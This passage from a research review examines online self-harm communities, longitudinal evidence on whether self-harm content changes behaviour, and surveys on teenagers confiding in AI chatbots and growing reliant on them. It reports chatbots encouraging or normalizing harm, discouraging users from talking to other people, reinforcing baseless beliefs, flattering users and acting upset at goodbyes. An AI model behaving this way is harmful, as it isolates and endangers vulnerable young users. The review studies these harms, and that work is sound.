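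The third reply starts with the same sympathy, because advice without it can sound like a scolding. It then asks about her safety, treats the nineteen days as an achievement, and presents "nobody here knows" as something she could change with help. It lets her choose whom to tell. It is also by far the hardest reply to write, and a member who is struggling may not be able to write it.

### What decides which reply a community gives

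No study in this group assigned people to different communities, so explanations of why some communities interrupt more than others are partly inference.

Rules and moderators are the most obvious influence. In the message board study, moderators on the strictest board blocked posts that might trigger self-harm. On boards with medium moderation they labelled them, and on the rest they did nothing. Moderation of this kind affects what people see, but it doesn't produce helpful replies. Adler and Adler (2008) studied 81 people who self-injured and found that communities differed in how strictly they regulated members and in their stance on self-harm, and that people considered a community's orientation when choosing one. A strict forum may have more helpful replies partly because people who don't want to be challenged go elsewhere.

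A platform's format also affects how people respond to self-harm posts. Forums encourage long answers to a particular person, while video sites encourage viewers to judge the video. People can't use an upvote or a "like" to ask whether someone is safe. Instagram falls somewhere in between. *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* describes one study in which 11.6% of 6,651 comments on self-harm posts asked the person to stop, while about half were part of more general discussion.

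Interrupting self-harm also carries a social risk. Where members prize authenticity, asking "have you thought about telling someone?" can sound like doubting how bad things are, so sympathy is safer. Members of SharpTalk lowered this risk by using hedges and disclaimers, which gave them a polite way to raise the subject.

Finally, someone has to be well enough to write a good reply. Glossop and colleagues interviewed a forum user who came back to answer others after becoming more stable. A community with many such members has more people who can ask a difficult question and stay for the answer. If most of those online are in crisis themselves, they may be able to offer only sympathy.

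### How replies relate to what happens next

The available studies use crude measures, such as the number of replies or upvotes. Ideally, researchers would follow individual posters to see whether those who got replies discouraging self-harm later self-harmed less.

De Choudhury and colleagues found that people on mental health forums who received fewer replies and upvotes were more likely to turn to a suicide support forum later. This doesn't prove that the lack of response made them worse, since people in deep distress may write posts that others find hard to answer. In a small Israeli study by Barak and Dolev-Cohen (2006), users who posted more in their first month on a forum run by professionals were less distressed in the following two months, but users as a whole did not become less distressed over the three months.

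A more recent analysis looked at which disclosures communities reward. Entwistle, Hoemann and colleagues (2025), in *Psychosocial dynamics of suicidality and nonsuicidal self-injury*, studied 992 Reddit users who said they had borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves intense, unstable emotions and in which self-harm is common. Posts that disclosed recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour had an average score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 5.7, against 3.5 for posts that did not mention suicidality. Posts about recent self-injury did not score higher than those that didn't mention it, and those that started a thread drew an average of 5.5 replies, against 7.6 for other threads.

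These differences are small, and the users were mostly adults, with an average age of 28 among the quarter who mentioned it. The findings also fit two opposite explanations. Upvotes may give people a sense of belonging that protects them, or may reward disclosures of suicidal thoughts and so encourage more of them. People whose disclosures get many upvotes should later disclose suicidal thoughts less often if the first explanation is right and more often if the second is, but Entwistle and colleagues did not test this.

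Averages may also hide opposite effects on different people. *Digital Catharsis or Harmful Exposure* (2024), an analysis of 1,989 Reddit posts about suicide and self-harm, concluded that the impact of using Reddit this way depends on the individual. In a survey by Murray and Fox (2006), many respondents credited their online group with reducing their self-harm, but 11% said the group had triggered it.

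## Whether exposure changes self-harm: reviews and longitudinal studies

Some members of online self-harm communities credit the group with helping them stop, and others blame it for making them worse. Either could be wrong, since nobody can know how they would have done without the group. Researchers have to compare people to learn whether the content itself changes self-harm, but those who see the most of it already differ from those who see none.

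### Selection, influence and the loop between them

Selection means that people who self-harm, or are likely to start, are more likely to look for self-harm content or to have it recommended to them. Influence means that seeing the content changes what they do, for worse or for better. The two can form a loop. A teenager who self-harms searches for others who do, finds content that makes it seem ordinary, self-harms more and searches again. Feeds that show people more of what they have looked at can speed this up.

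A one-off survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because they all predict that people who have seen more self-harm content will self-harm more. They differ in what they predict will happen over time.

| Main explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Selection | Distress or self-harm comes before exposure. The link mostly disappears among people who were equally distressed to begin with, and content seen by chance predicts little. |
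| Influence | Exposure comes before a change in self-harm, even in people who had never self-harmed. Content seen by chance matters too, and its effect should fade when exposure stops. |
| Loop | Exposure predicts later self-harm, and self-harm predicts later exposure. |

A third factor, such as bullying or depression, can also cause both exposure and self-harm. Tørmoen, Myhre and colleagues (2023), in *A nationwide study on time spent on social media and self-harm*, surveyed 37,268 Norwegian students in grades 8 to 11. Those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had 2.74 times the odds of having self-harmed in the past year. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Adjusting for other differences between the students reduced the ratio to 1.49.

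Even the lower figure may be wrong in either direction. An unmeasured cause would make it too high. But if social media itself lowers mood, adjusting for mood removes part of a real effect. The survey also measured hours online, which is a poor measure of what the students saw.

### Four reviews, and few studies over time

In their 2017 review of young people's internet use and self-harm, Marchant and colleagues sorted studies by type of use and labelled the influence each one reported as positive, negative or mixed. In their corrected tables, five of the seven studies of internet addiction are labelled negative and two mixed. Of the 14 articles on forums, nine are labelled positive and five mixed.

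This evidence does not show that forums are safe. The reviewers rated six of the seven addiction studies as high quality, but only two of the 14 forum articles. Five of the nine positive articles came from SharpTalk alone. The positive label can also obscure risks, as with the message board study by Whitlock and her co-authors, which counts as positive despite the posts about techniques and concealment.

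Several studies in the tables show how hard it is to infer cause from correlation. Eichenberg (2008) found that 164 users of suicide forums had fewer suicidal thoughts after using them, but people tend to look for help when they feel worst, so many might have improved anyway. In a survey of 75,066 Korean students, heavy internet users were the most likely to have suicidal thoughts, but non-users were worse off than moderate users, which exposure can't explain. Another Korean study, by Park and colleagues (2013), found that problematic internet use and suicidal thoughts each predicted the other, as one would expect if each made the other worse.

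Three later reviews looked more closely at content. *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* (2021), by the same team, covered images and videos. *Self-harm and suicidal content online, harmful or helpful* (2022), by Brennan, Saraiva and colleagues at the University of Leeds, covered every kind of content but only included research indexed since 2015. *Viewing self-harm images on the internet and social media platforms* (2023), by Susi, Glover-Ford and colleagues, focused on how images affect viewers.

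| Review | Studies | Quality ratings |
|---|---|---|
| *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing* | 19, in 20 articles | 11 articles high, 7 moderate, 2 low |
| Brennan and colleagues | 87 | 38% scored 4 or 5 out of 5, 36% scored 3, 25% scored lower |
| Susi and colleagues | 15 | 8 high, 5 medium, 2 low |

These ratings overstate how well the studies can answer the causal question, because a careful interview study can earn a high rating without being able to show causation. In the review by Susi and colleagues, most of the qualitative studies were high quality, while the quantitative ones were mostly low or medium. All 15 studies reported harmful effects and nine also reported protective ones, but none established causation or even the direction of the relationship. A third of these studies were also in the 2021 review, so the agreement between the reviews is weaker evidence than it seems.

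Brennan and colleagues reviewed far more studies but faced much the same difficulty. Fifty-one of the 87 examined only the content, and just four had any longitudinal element. The team concluded that explicit instruction or encouragement is likely to do harm and has no known benefit, so platforms should remove it where they can. They found that the effect of most other material depended on who was looking, why, in what state of mind and on what kind of site.

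They also criticised the idea of normalization, which researchers often apply to any discussion of self-harm. Hearing that others self-harm might encourage someone to do it or make them less ashamed to ask for help. A study that counts both as normalization can't show which has happened.

### Looking for imitation

The 2021 review found some signs of imitation and reinforcement. In interviews, people described copying what they had seen. On Instagram, pictures of injuries drew about twice as many comments as other pictures under the same hashtags, and pictures of more severe injuries drew even more. If attention is rewarding, this gives people a reason to post again, and perhaps to injure themselves more seriously.

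Two analyses of timing did not support this. Brown and colleagues (2018) looked for clusters of self-injury pictures on Instagram, which might appear if one person's post prompted others, and found none. Poonai and colleagues (2018) studied the effect of the publicity that a teenager's video about bullying and self-harm received after the teenager's death. They used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before and after an event, and found no significant change in emergency visits for suicidal thoughts and self-harm among 11-to-17-year-olds in Ontario.

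Neither result rules out imitation. People can find an Instagram picture months after someone posts it, so copying doesn't necessarily produce a cluster. People may also copy self-harm offline without posting a picture of it. The Canadian video got the most coverage outside Ontario, and emergency departments see only a small part of self-harm.

Surveys that ask people how exposure affected them get very different answers depending on who responds. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, about three quarters of respondents with a history of self-harm said they had done the same or something very similar after seeing it online. In the national Australian survey by Robinson and colleagues, a minority of those exposed reported self-harming as a result, although young people were more likely to report this than older adults. A survey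 about self-harm content probably attracts people affected by it, which may explain much of the gap. Respondents are also judging the cause of their own behaviour, sometimes years later.

### The Instagram panel

The best-known attempt to measure exposure first and self-harm later is a study by Arendt, Scherr and Romer (2019), summarized in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Self-harm Images on Instagram Associated with Subsequent Self-harm in Viewers*. The researchers surveyed 729 US adults aged 18 to 29 in May 2018 and again a month later. More than 80% were women.

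At the first survey, 43% had seen a self-harm post on Instagram. Of these, 80% had come across it by accident, 59% had found it emotionally disturbing and 32% said they had then harmed themselves in the same or a very similar way. People who had seen such posts were more likely to report self-harm at the second survey, after the researchers controlled for earlier self-harm. They also had more suicidal thoughts and a higher risk of suicide. According to Susi and colleagues, the link remained after controlling for exposure through other media, friends and family.

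This is what we would expect if exposure influenced self-harm, and because much of the exposure was accidental, deliberate searching explains less of the link. But accidental exposure isn't random, since someone who follows accounts about depression is more likely to come across a self-harm post. The researchers could not rule out that some people were already getting worse in May, which could have led both to the posts they saw and to self-harm in June. They also recruited through gaming sites and told people that the survey was partly about suicide, which may have attracted those already worried about it. Romer concluded that whether or not the posts cause self-harm by themselves, they reach vulnerable young people and may encourage it.

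Other longitudinal studies have mixed results. Scherr and Reinemann (2016) followed 1,377 people in Germany to test whether being suicidal leads people to online health forums. Being suicidal was linked to forum use at a single point in time, but the link was gone a month later. Dunlop and colleagues (2011) found that among 719 Americans aged 14 to 24, hearing about suicides through discussion forums was linked to an increase in suicidal thoughts, but hearing about them through social networking sites was not. That could mean forums are more harmful, or that people who are becoming suicidal prefer them.

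### A year of repeated exposure

A larger and more recent study, *Trajectories of Persistent Exposure to Self-Harm–Encouraging Websites and Subsequent Mental Health Outcomes* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and Banyard, 2026), followed 2,197 Americans aged 13 to 22. In two surveys a year apart, participants reported whether they had visited or seen websites that encouraged suicide, self-injury or extreme weight control. Participants decided for themselves what counted as a website, so some may have included social media.

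Exposure tended to last, with about 70% of those who reported it in the first survey reporting it again in the second. Only about 10% of the others newly reported it. The researchers compared people exposed at both surveys with people exposed at neither. For each outcome, they left out anyone who already had that problem at the first survey, and they adjusted for earlier depression, anxiety and other difficulties.

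| Outcome at the second survey | Exposed at neither survey | Exposed at both | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | 21.3% | 33.4% | 1.88 (1.24–2.86) |
| Self-injury | 10.2% | 25.7% | 3.14 (2.05–4.80) |
| Disordered eating | 5.3% | 11.7% | 2.46 (1.54–3.93) |

People who reported exposure only at the second survey also had higher odds of self-injury (2.32), but not clearly higher odds of the other two outcomes.

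These differences are large, but it is less clear than the design suggests that exposure came before self-injury. The second survey measured recent exposure and the outcomes together, so a teenager who began to self-injure in the spring and looked for such websites in the summer would appear as newly exposed and newly self-injuring, even though the self-injury came first. The first survey also asked only about self-injury in the previous two weeks, so it would have missed anyone who had self-injured for years but not in those two weeks.

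The 176 people who reported exposure at the first survey but not the second may be the most useful group for the causal question, since only their exposure clearly came before the outcome. They showed no significant increase in any of the three problems. Perhaps the influence fades once people stop visiting, or perhaps people who were recovering lost interest in the websites. The study could also have missed a moderate effect because the group is small.

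### Dated episodes and platform records

Records of what people did online don't depend on their memory. *Visual content and thematic analyses of images shared on social media* (Bye, Trevillion and colleagues, 2026) drew on a cohort of 362 patients aged 13 to 25 at a London mental health trust. Participants uploaded copies of their social media data, and the researchers matched these to self-harm episodes dated from monthly questionnaires and health records. Over six months, 122 participants self-harmed at least once.

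Only 20 of them had usable images from the week before an episode, the day itself or the week after. None of their 99 images showed self-harm, and the four that mentioned self-harm or suicide mostly encouraged people to seek help. The participants posted only six of the images on the day they self-harmed, so Bye and colleagues suggest that young people may withdraw from social media that day. But 99 images spread evenly over 15 days would be six or seven a day, so six is not a clear drop.

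The study covers only what these young people posted, so it can't test whether what they saw influenced them. It does show that researchers can match platform records to dated episodes, but participants chose what to share, the platforms made the data hard to obtain, and no images came from TikTok, Snapchat or YouTube. Susi and colleagues recommend diary studies as another approach. Participants report at short intervals on their mood, what they have seen and what they have done, so they have less to misremember and the order of events is easier to establish.

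### How images may act, and on whom

Susi and colleagues used their findings to build a model for future studies to test. In the model, an image's effect depends on the viewer's existing vulnerability, such as a history of self-harm or earlier exposure to images, and on the context, including the viewer's mood, the type of image and whether they meant to see it. The effect also depends on how the viewer and other people interpret the image, partly through the comments beneath it. All of these factors can change with repeated exposure, so the same image may affect the same person differently at different times.

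The model needs so many parts because the same image can affect viewers in opposite ways. In five of the 15 studies, viewers compared their own self-harm with what they saw. Some felt proud if theirs was worse and others felt they had failed if it was not, which could push them to injure themselves more severely. Yet severe images put some people off. An average across all viewers could therefore be near zero while some were getting worse and others better.

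Experience of self-harm also seems to affect how people respond to images. In a survey by Sternudd (2012), people who had self-harmed for longer, or had stopped, were more likely to describe images as helpful, while those with less experience or more frequent current self-harm were more negative. In the survey about platform policies, 53% of respondents said the effect depended on how they felt at the time, 35% said their mood got worse and only 1.5% said it improved.

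Influence would be easiest to recognise in people who have never self-harmed, but the model is weakest for them because at least 11 of the 15 studies involved people who already had a history of self-harm or suicidal thoughts. In a British cohort described by Brennan and colleagues, 14.9% of young people who had never self-harmed had used the internet in ways related to self-harm, so such use is not rare among them.

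### Size and direction

The evidence for selection is stronger than the evidence for influence. Most people in the interview studies had self-harmed before they looked for this content online, and Mitchell and colleagues found that private, deliberate reasons for visiting a website predicted exposure a year later. Influence is plausible, particularly when content explicitly encourages self-harm and for people who are already struggling, but no study has isolated its effect.

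In the study by Mitchell and colleagues, among people with no recent self-injury at the first survey, about 26 in 100 of those exposed at both surveys later reported it, compared with 10 in 100 of those exposed at neither. Repeated exposure would account for about 15 extra cases per 100 people if the whole gap were due to influence, and none if it were all due to selection. The true figure is probably in between, and better adjustment for past self-harm would probably lower the upper end.

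Researchers can't ethically settle the question by randomly assigning teenagers to months of harmful content, but they can run short experiments. Lewis and colleagues (2018) showed YouTube comments to 61 people with a history of self-harm. Hopeful comments improved their attitudes towards recovery, while hopeless comments did not make those attitudes more hopeless. This is evidence that comments can have a helpful influence, but the study measured attitudes just after reading, not later self-harm.

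### The same problem with AI confidants

A study of teenagers who confide in chatbots would have a selection problem. In the study by Mitchell and colleagues, people who had visited harmful websites because of privacy, embarrassment, curiosity or having no one offline to ask had 1.8 to 3.2 times the odds of still reporting exposure a year later. Chatbots appeal to people for much the same reasons. Heavy users would therefore probably be more distressed than other teenagers, as some surveys find, even if chatbots had no effect on them.

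The effect of exposure is in one respect harder to isolate with chatbots than with websites. People exposed to websites by accident were much less likely to report exposure again (odds ratio 0.28), so they offer at least an imperfect comparison with those who went looking. Chatbots offer little equivalent, because users usually bring up self-harm themselves. The replies also depend on what the user writes, so two teenagers using the same product may see quite different things, partly because one was more distressed to begin with.

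Researchers would need to measure self-harm and distress before a teenager starts confiding in a chatbot, then track the conversations and any later episodes of self-harm by date. They may also be able to learn from product updates. If a company changes how its chatbot replies to everyone on the same day, the users just before and just after the change should be much the same people, so differences in who was using the chatbot would be unlikely to explain a sudden shift in outcomes.

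## Who confides in AI and how reliance grows: surveys and users' posts

More teenagers in England and Wales use chatbots for mental health support than use forums. *1 in 4 Teens Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Friedman, 2025) reports that 25% of those surveyed for the Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* had used a chatbot this way in the past year, compared with 22% for mental health websites, 18% for chat groups and forums, and 15% for mental health apps.

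The share of young people in the US who ask chatbots for mental health advice is rising quickly. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had done so. A similar survey had put the figure at 13.1%. Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* dates that survey to February and March 2025, so the rise took eight or nine months, though RAND's announcement, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), describes it as a year's growth. In the November survey, about as many had asked a chatbot for advice as had received counselling from a professional (19.8%).

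Other surveys give very different figures. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* describes a survey of more than 1,300 young people, which the suicide prevention charity ran with the research company Surgo Health. Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026) covers a Pew Research Center survey, and Sandle's *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (2026) covers new research on adolescents in England.

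| Survey | Who answered | What they had used AI for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | US, aged 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | About 32% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | England and Wales, aged 13–17 | Mental health support in the past year | 25% |
| McBain and colleagues | US, aged 12–21 | Advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Pew, reported by Silberling | US teenagers | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
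| The Jed Foundation and Surgo Health | US, aged 13–24 | Mental health support | 12% |
| Research reported by Sandle | England, adolescents | Mental health support | Nearly 3% |

(Common Sense Media gives 37% of children who use AI, which works out at about 32% of all the children in its survey.)

Question wording probably explains much of the spread. A teenager who complains to ChatGPT about a friend has discussed a personal problem, but may not think of it as mental health support. The two English figures are harder to reconcile because both are about mental health support, so quoting "a quarter of teenagers" without the lower estimate would be unwise. None of these questions were about self-harm, so the number of teenagers who tell a chatbot about it is still unknown.

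### Who confides in AI, and who knows about it

Young people who are lonely or have been involved in serious violence are more likely than others to confide in AI. In Common Sense Media's census, 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least sometimes had discussed feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. The Youth Endowment Fund found that 38% of teenagers who had been victims of serious violence and 44% of those who had committed it had used a chatbot for mental health support, compared with 23% of other teenagers.

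The Jed Foundation collected data from more than 5,500 students at 21 US schools and school districts between October 2025 and April 2026. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that students who used AI when in distress had worse mental health and were also more likely to have had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, said the data can't show whether AI use contributes to these problems or students who already have them turn to AI.

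Many of these young people are also in touch with professionals. McBain and colleagues found that those who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had 1.89 times the odds of having asked a chatbot for advice. Others have little help besides chatbots. Among the English and Welsh teenagers, only 18% of those who suspected they had a mental health or neurodevelopmental condition and 37% of those with a diagnosis were receiving any treatment or support.

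Of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for advice, 63.3% had told no one they had done so. That is about one in eight of everyone surveyed. They may still have told someone about their distress, such as a friend, without mentioning the chatbot. But secrecy makes it harder for anyone else to notice a bad reply. Common Sense Media found that 17% of children who used chatbots had seen something they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult.

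McBain and colleagues found that 91.7% of users said the advice was at least somewhat helpful. They caution that these ratings may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter people more than the quality of the advice.

Most of this use is too occasional to count as reliance, since more than half of those who sought advice did so less than once a month. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026) reports that Surgo Health classed only 9% of young AI users as "emotionally entangled superusers". Young people who reported being bullied were 3.6 times as likely to be in this group. In the census, 42% of daily users said it would be hard to go without AI for a month, but this covers homework and entertainment as well as emotional support. More relevantly, a quarter of children who had discussed their feelings with AI sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do.

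### Why people tell a chatbot and not a person

The most detailed evidence on motives comes from adults. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) coded 230 Reddit posts about AI and severe distress to find out what led people to chatbots, what happened in the conversations and what people wanted to be different. They then used the results to write a survey. The coders agreed only moderately on how to label passages, so the categories are better seen as a source of survey questions than as a firm classification.

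The survey covered 202 US adults with an average age of 38. All had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had recent mental health problems. About half (51.5%) had thought about suicide in that year, and 20.8% had injured themselves without suicidal intent. Most (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

The most common reason for choosing AI over a person was not wanting to burden or worry anyone, which 62.4% selected. Only 40.1% said they had no one they trusted to talk to, so many were trying not to burden people they could have told. When asked for their most important reason, 49.0% named a concern about other people, such as burdening them or being judged, and 18.8% named an obstacle to getting care. The questionnaire listed more reasons about other people than about obstacles to care, which probably widened this gap.

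These reasons are similar to those that the young Australians surveyed by Robinson and colleagues gave for seeking support on social media.

| Reason | Australians aged 15–25, social media | US adults, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not wanting to burden or worry others | 47.5% | 62.4% |
| Avoiding stigma or judgement | 32.6% | 53.0% |
| No one to talk to | 35.5% | 40.1% |
| Professional help out of reach | 19.1% | 30.7% (cost), 29.2% (delay) |

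The surveys differ too much in age, wording and recruitment to compare their percentages, but wanting to spare other people is the top reason in both columns. Younger AI users give a similar reason. Surgo Health reports that many of the young people it surveyed with the Jed Foundation didn't want to be a burden and found a chatbot easier to talk to than anyone they knew. In that survey, 65% of those who had used AI for their mental health had no one they trusted to confide in, and this lack seems to matter more to them than to the American adults.

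The adults' reasons included thinking their problem wasn't serious enough for professional help (27.7%) and fearing what might happen if they told a professional (21.3%). One participant's husband had Alzheimer's disease, and no one else could look after him if the participant were hospitalized. The Israeli woman whose group home threatened to send her to a psychiatric hospital had a similar reason to keep quiet.

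A chatbot can therefore meet some of the needs that draw people to self-harm communities, because it is private, is available at night and doesn't get upset. But it can't offer shared experience, the chance to help someone else, or the example of a person who has stopped self-harming.

Teenagers also use chatbots for reasons that hardly feature in research on self-harm communities, such as writing stories, talking to a favourite character or inventing a parent or partner. They may start to confide in an app they opened for fun.

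Varadarajan and colleagues point to experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and how good those others would feel about helping. Someone who always takes their distress to a chatbot has fewer chances to discover this. Some of the East London pupils did discover it, and felt more understood once other people knew about their self-harm.

### Similar benefits, unequal harms

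Three quarters of the adults said the conversations were often or very often helpful or relieving, and only 3.0% said they were harmful or destabilizing that often.

People who had thought about suicide in the past year reported about the same benefits as others but more harm. They scored higher on reliance (by 0.47 standard deviations), harmful or destabilizing experiences (0.42) and attachment to a particular chatbot or character (0.35). These differences are small to moderate. The largest difference (0.57) was in how much they had experienced harmful chatbot behaviour: encouraging or normalizing something harmful, discouraging them from talking to other people, or reinforcing a baseless belief.

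More than half of participants (54.0%) reported at least one of the three. The figure was 44.1% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among those who had them and 90.5% among the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital. Heavier users did not report more of it, so time spent with chatbots doesn't explain the pattern. People in more distress may raise subjects that chatbots handle badly, or may notice and remember bad replies more. Younger participants also reported more harm and reliance without using AI more often. This is worrying for teenagers, although everyone in the survey was at least 18.

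Participants also ranked six ways a chatbot might respond to someone who says they are thinking about suicide. Three offered crisis resources or a handover to a person, and three continued the conversation. People with no recent suicidal thoughts ranked the responses offering resources or a handover 1.30 places higher on average than the other three. The gap was 0.54 among those with suicidal thoughts and 0.07, effectively no preference, among those with two or more signs of high risk. The people most likely to need another person's help were therefore the least keen on being handed over to one, though as a group they weren't opposed to it. The rankings measure preferences and don't show which responses would keep people safe.

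Nearly nine in ten participants had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support. These suggestions were not detectably linked to contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% interval 0.66 to 1.86) or a trusted person (0.91, 0.59 to 1.39). Suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were linked to contacting a trusted person (2.00, 1.34 to 3.49). They were also more strongly linked to contacting a professional than suggestions of professional or crisis support were.

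This finding is promising for chatbot design, but it is only a correlation. A chatbot may be more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has already mentioned one, and people with close friends are more likely to contact them anyway. Participants were also recalling up to a year of conversations, none of which the researchers saw. Trials of crisis referral can test the idea properly.

For 16.3% of participants, AI was the only support they used, and 70% of this group had thought about suicide in the past year. The survey can't show whether AI had replaced other support or they had none to begin with.

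### How reliance grows in teenagers' own accounts

Two studies of Reddit posts describe how teenagers come to rely on chatbots. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts from a forum about Character.AI, written between January 2023 and April 2025, when the app still admitted 13-year-olds. The 291 writers said they were 13 to 17. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) searched 260 Reddit communities and analysed 3,930 posts. It relied on a language model's estimate, based on the text, of whether each writer was probably a teenager, so some may have been adults.

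Both teams searched for words to do with attachment, dependence or quitting. The posts they found therefore describe teenagers who were worried about their use or found it hard to give up, and can't show how common this is among all users. The stages below also combine many people's accounts. Few posts described all of them, which is one reason the percentages from the 318 posts are low.

| Stage | What the post described | Share of posts |
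|---|---|---|
| First use | Coping with stress or distress | 12.3% |
| First use | Loneliness or isolation | 7.6% |
| First use | A creative outlet | 3.1% |
| Attachment | Strong emotional bonds with bots | 13.5% |
| Displacement | Putting the app before everything else | 12.6% |
| Displacement | Losing relationships, growing isolation | 7.6% |
| Trying to stop | Frustration with their own use | 18.9% |
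| Trying to stop | Quitting and then returning | 4.7% |
| Leaving | Realizing that use was unhealthy | 12.6% |
| Leaving | New friends, a partner or other contact | 5.7% |
| Leaving | Finding the app too censored | 5.4% |

**First use.** Teenagers who explained why they had started using chatbots mostly gave emotional reasons. Some wanted to say things they couldn't tell anyone in their lives, and others had just gone through a breakup. Several created a character to act as a missing parent. A smaller group came for stories, role-play or celebrity bots, and some of them became just as attached.

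Some users found relief in a chatbot because it answered immediately and no one was there to judge. In the larger study, one user found it easier to describe panic through a role-play scene than to explain it directly. Another practised romantic conversations, then felt confident enough to tell a crush how they felt, and did. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reports that short-term relief was common among young users but did not consistently lead to good experiences over time. Neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI took the place of care.

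**Repeated disclosure.** The teenager then goes back to the app whenever the feeling returns. One teenager used the app only occasionally before becoming depressed, then began using it daily. Each conversation brings some comfort, which gives the teenager a reason to open the app the next time.

Attachment means that the user begins to care about a particular character. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi think the relationship feels mutual because the chatbot responds to what the user has just said, seems to remember their past together and has a recognizable personality. Users could feel attached even when they knew the character was artificial. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Some characters reacted to a goodbye as if they were upset. Experiments can test whether a chatbot's style causes attachment.

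Some members of self-harm communities felt a similar guilt, because they thought they would let the others down if they harmed themselves again. Their loyalty to the group gave them a reason to stay safe, while a teenager who feels loyal to an AI character mostly has a reason to keep using the app.

AI use begins to displace other parts of teenagers' lives. Teenagers wrote about losing sleep, skipping classes and giving up drawing or fan fiction. One reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, and another had stopped replying to the friend who introduced them to the app. Conversations with people can also start to seem slow and demanding by comparison. In an earlier survey, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, about one in three teenage users had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person. Some of them might otherwise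 have told no one, so this alone doesn't show that AI displaced conversations with people.

Many teenagers tried to stop by deleting the app when they felt determined, then reinstalled it when they felt low. Some missed their characters or felt they had abandoned them. Outages and updates also distressed users. One had a panic attack on finding the site down, and when an update changed a character's personality, others described it as a death or a breakup. When a self-harm community closes or changes its rules, its members can sometimes find one another elsewhere, but users who copied a character to another service found that it didn't feel like the same companion.

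**Leaving.** Some teenagers left after realizing what they had missed, such as a whole summer. Embarrassment also helped some leave, as several couldn't imagine telling future friends about their chats. Others drifted away once they had friends, a job or a partner. About 11% of the posts asked the forum how to quit, presumably because the teenagers expected other users to understand. The study covers only their posts, so it can't show whether the advice worked.

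Some left because stricter filters had made the app dull or irritating. Stricter filters reduce use but do nothing about the loneliness that led to it, and a few teenagers tried similar apps. In the larger study, one user had relied on an app to manage their mental health, then lost access because they were a minor. Other users supported limits on sexual content but objected to losing the emotional and creative uses too. They wanted time to adjust and somewhere else to go.

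### Where reliance becomes overreliance

It is hard to say at which of these stages reliance becomes a problem. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that the amount of use can't show this, because no one knows how much emotional support from an AI is too much. In their view, reliance becomes overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces a person's autonomy. They treat harm as a separate question, since someone may rely heavily on a chatbot without being harmed.

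Researchers looked for 14 behaviours, drawn from earlier studies, in 114 conversations that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated. They excluded conversations that were purely role-play. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but harm connected to the AI appeared in only 10.5%.

The first figure makes overreliance look more common than it probably is. The most common behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion (58 of the 114 conversations), which included asking a character about its life as a spy. The next was sharing details of one's private life (35), which is only disclosure. Behaviours closer to the definition of overreliance were much rarer. Five conversations included a claim that only the AI could meet the user's needs, five included a statement that the user didn't need to talk to other people, and one showed the user returning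 compulsively.

Some of the overlap between overreliance and harm also comes from the definitions, because emotional dependence was one of the 14 behaviours and dependency was among the most common harms. Transcripts can't show most harms anyway, since a user who has stopped seeing friends, for example, may never mention it to the chatbot.

The distinction is still useful for thinking about teenagers. It implies that a 15-year-old who tells a chatbot about a bad day every evening isn't necessarily overreliant. It would be more worrying if she could no longer decide anything without asking it, or had stopped telling her sister things because the chatbot was easier. But the study provides little evidence about how a user moves from regular use to overreliance, because half the chat histories with usable dates covered only a few hours or less.

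### Addiction or compensation

Many teenagers in the 318 posts called themselves addicted. Namvarpour and colleagues compared their accounts with a standard model of behavioural addiction, which has six parts:

- The activity dominates the person's life (salience).
- It changes their mood.
- They need more of it over time (tolerance).
- They feel bad without it (withdrawal).
- It causes conflict with other people or within themselves.
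- They go back to it after stopping (relapse).

The researchers found examples of all six. Conflict was the most common, and often meant that teenagers wanted to stop but felt they couldn't.

Researchers can use the model to describe these accounts, but this doesn't show that the teenagers were addicted. The search terms included "addict", "craving" and "quit", and the coders were looking for the six parts. The evidence for some parts is thin. Only 1.6% of posts described needing more time or deeper engagement to feel satisfied. The most common sign of withdrawal was being upset or frustrated by changes to the app (6.9%), which could equally be grief or annoyance. The researchers prefer the term "overreliance", and note that other scholars warn against calling frequent use an addiction unless it causes distress or gets in the way of daily life.

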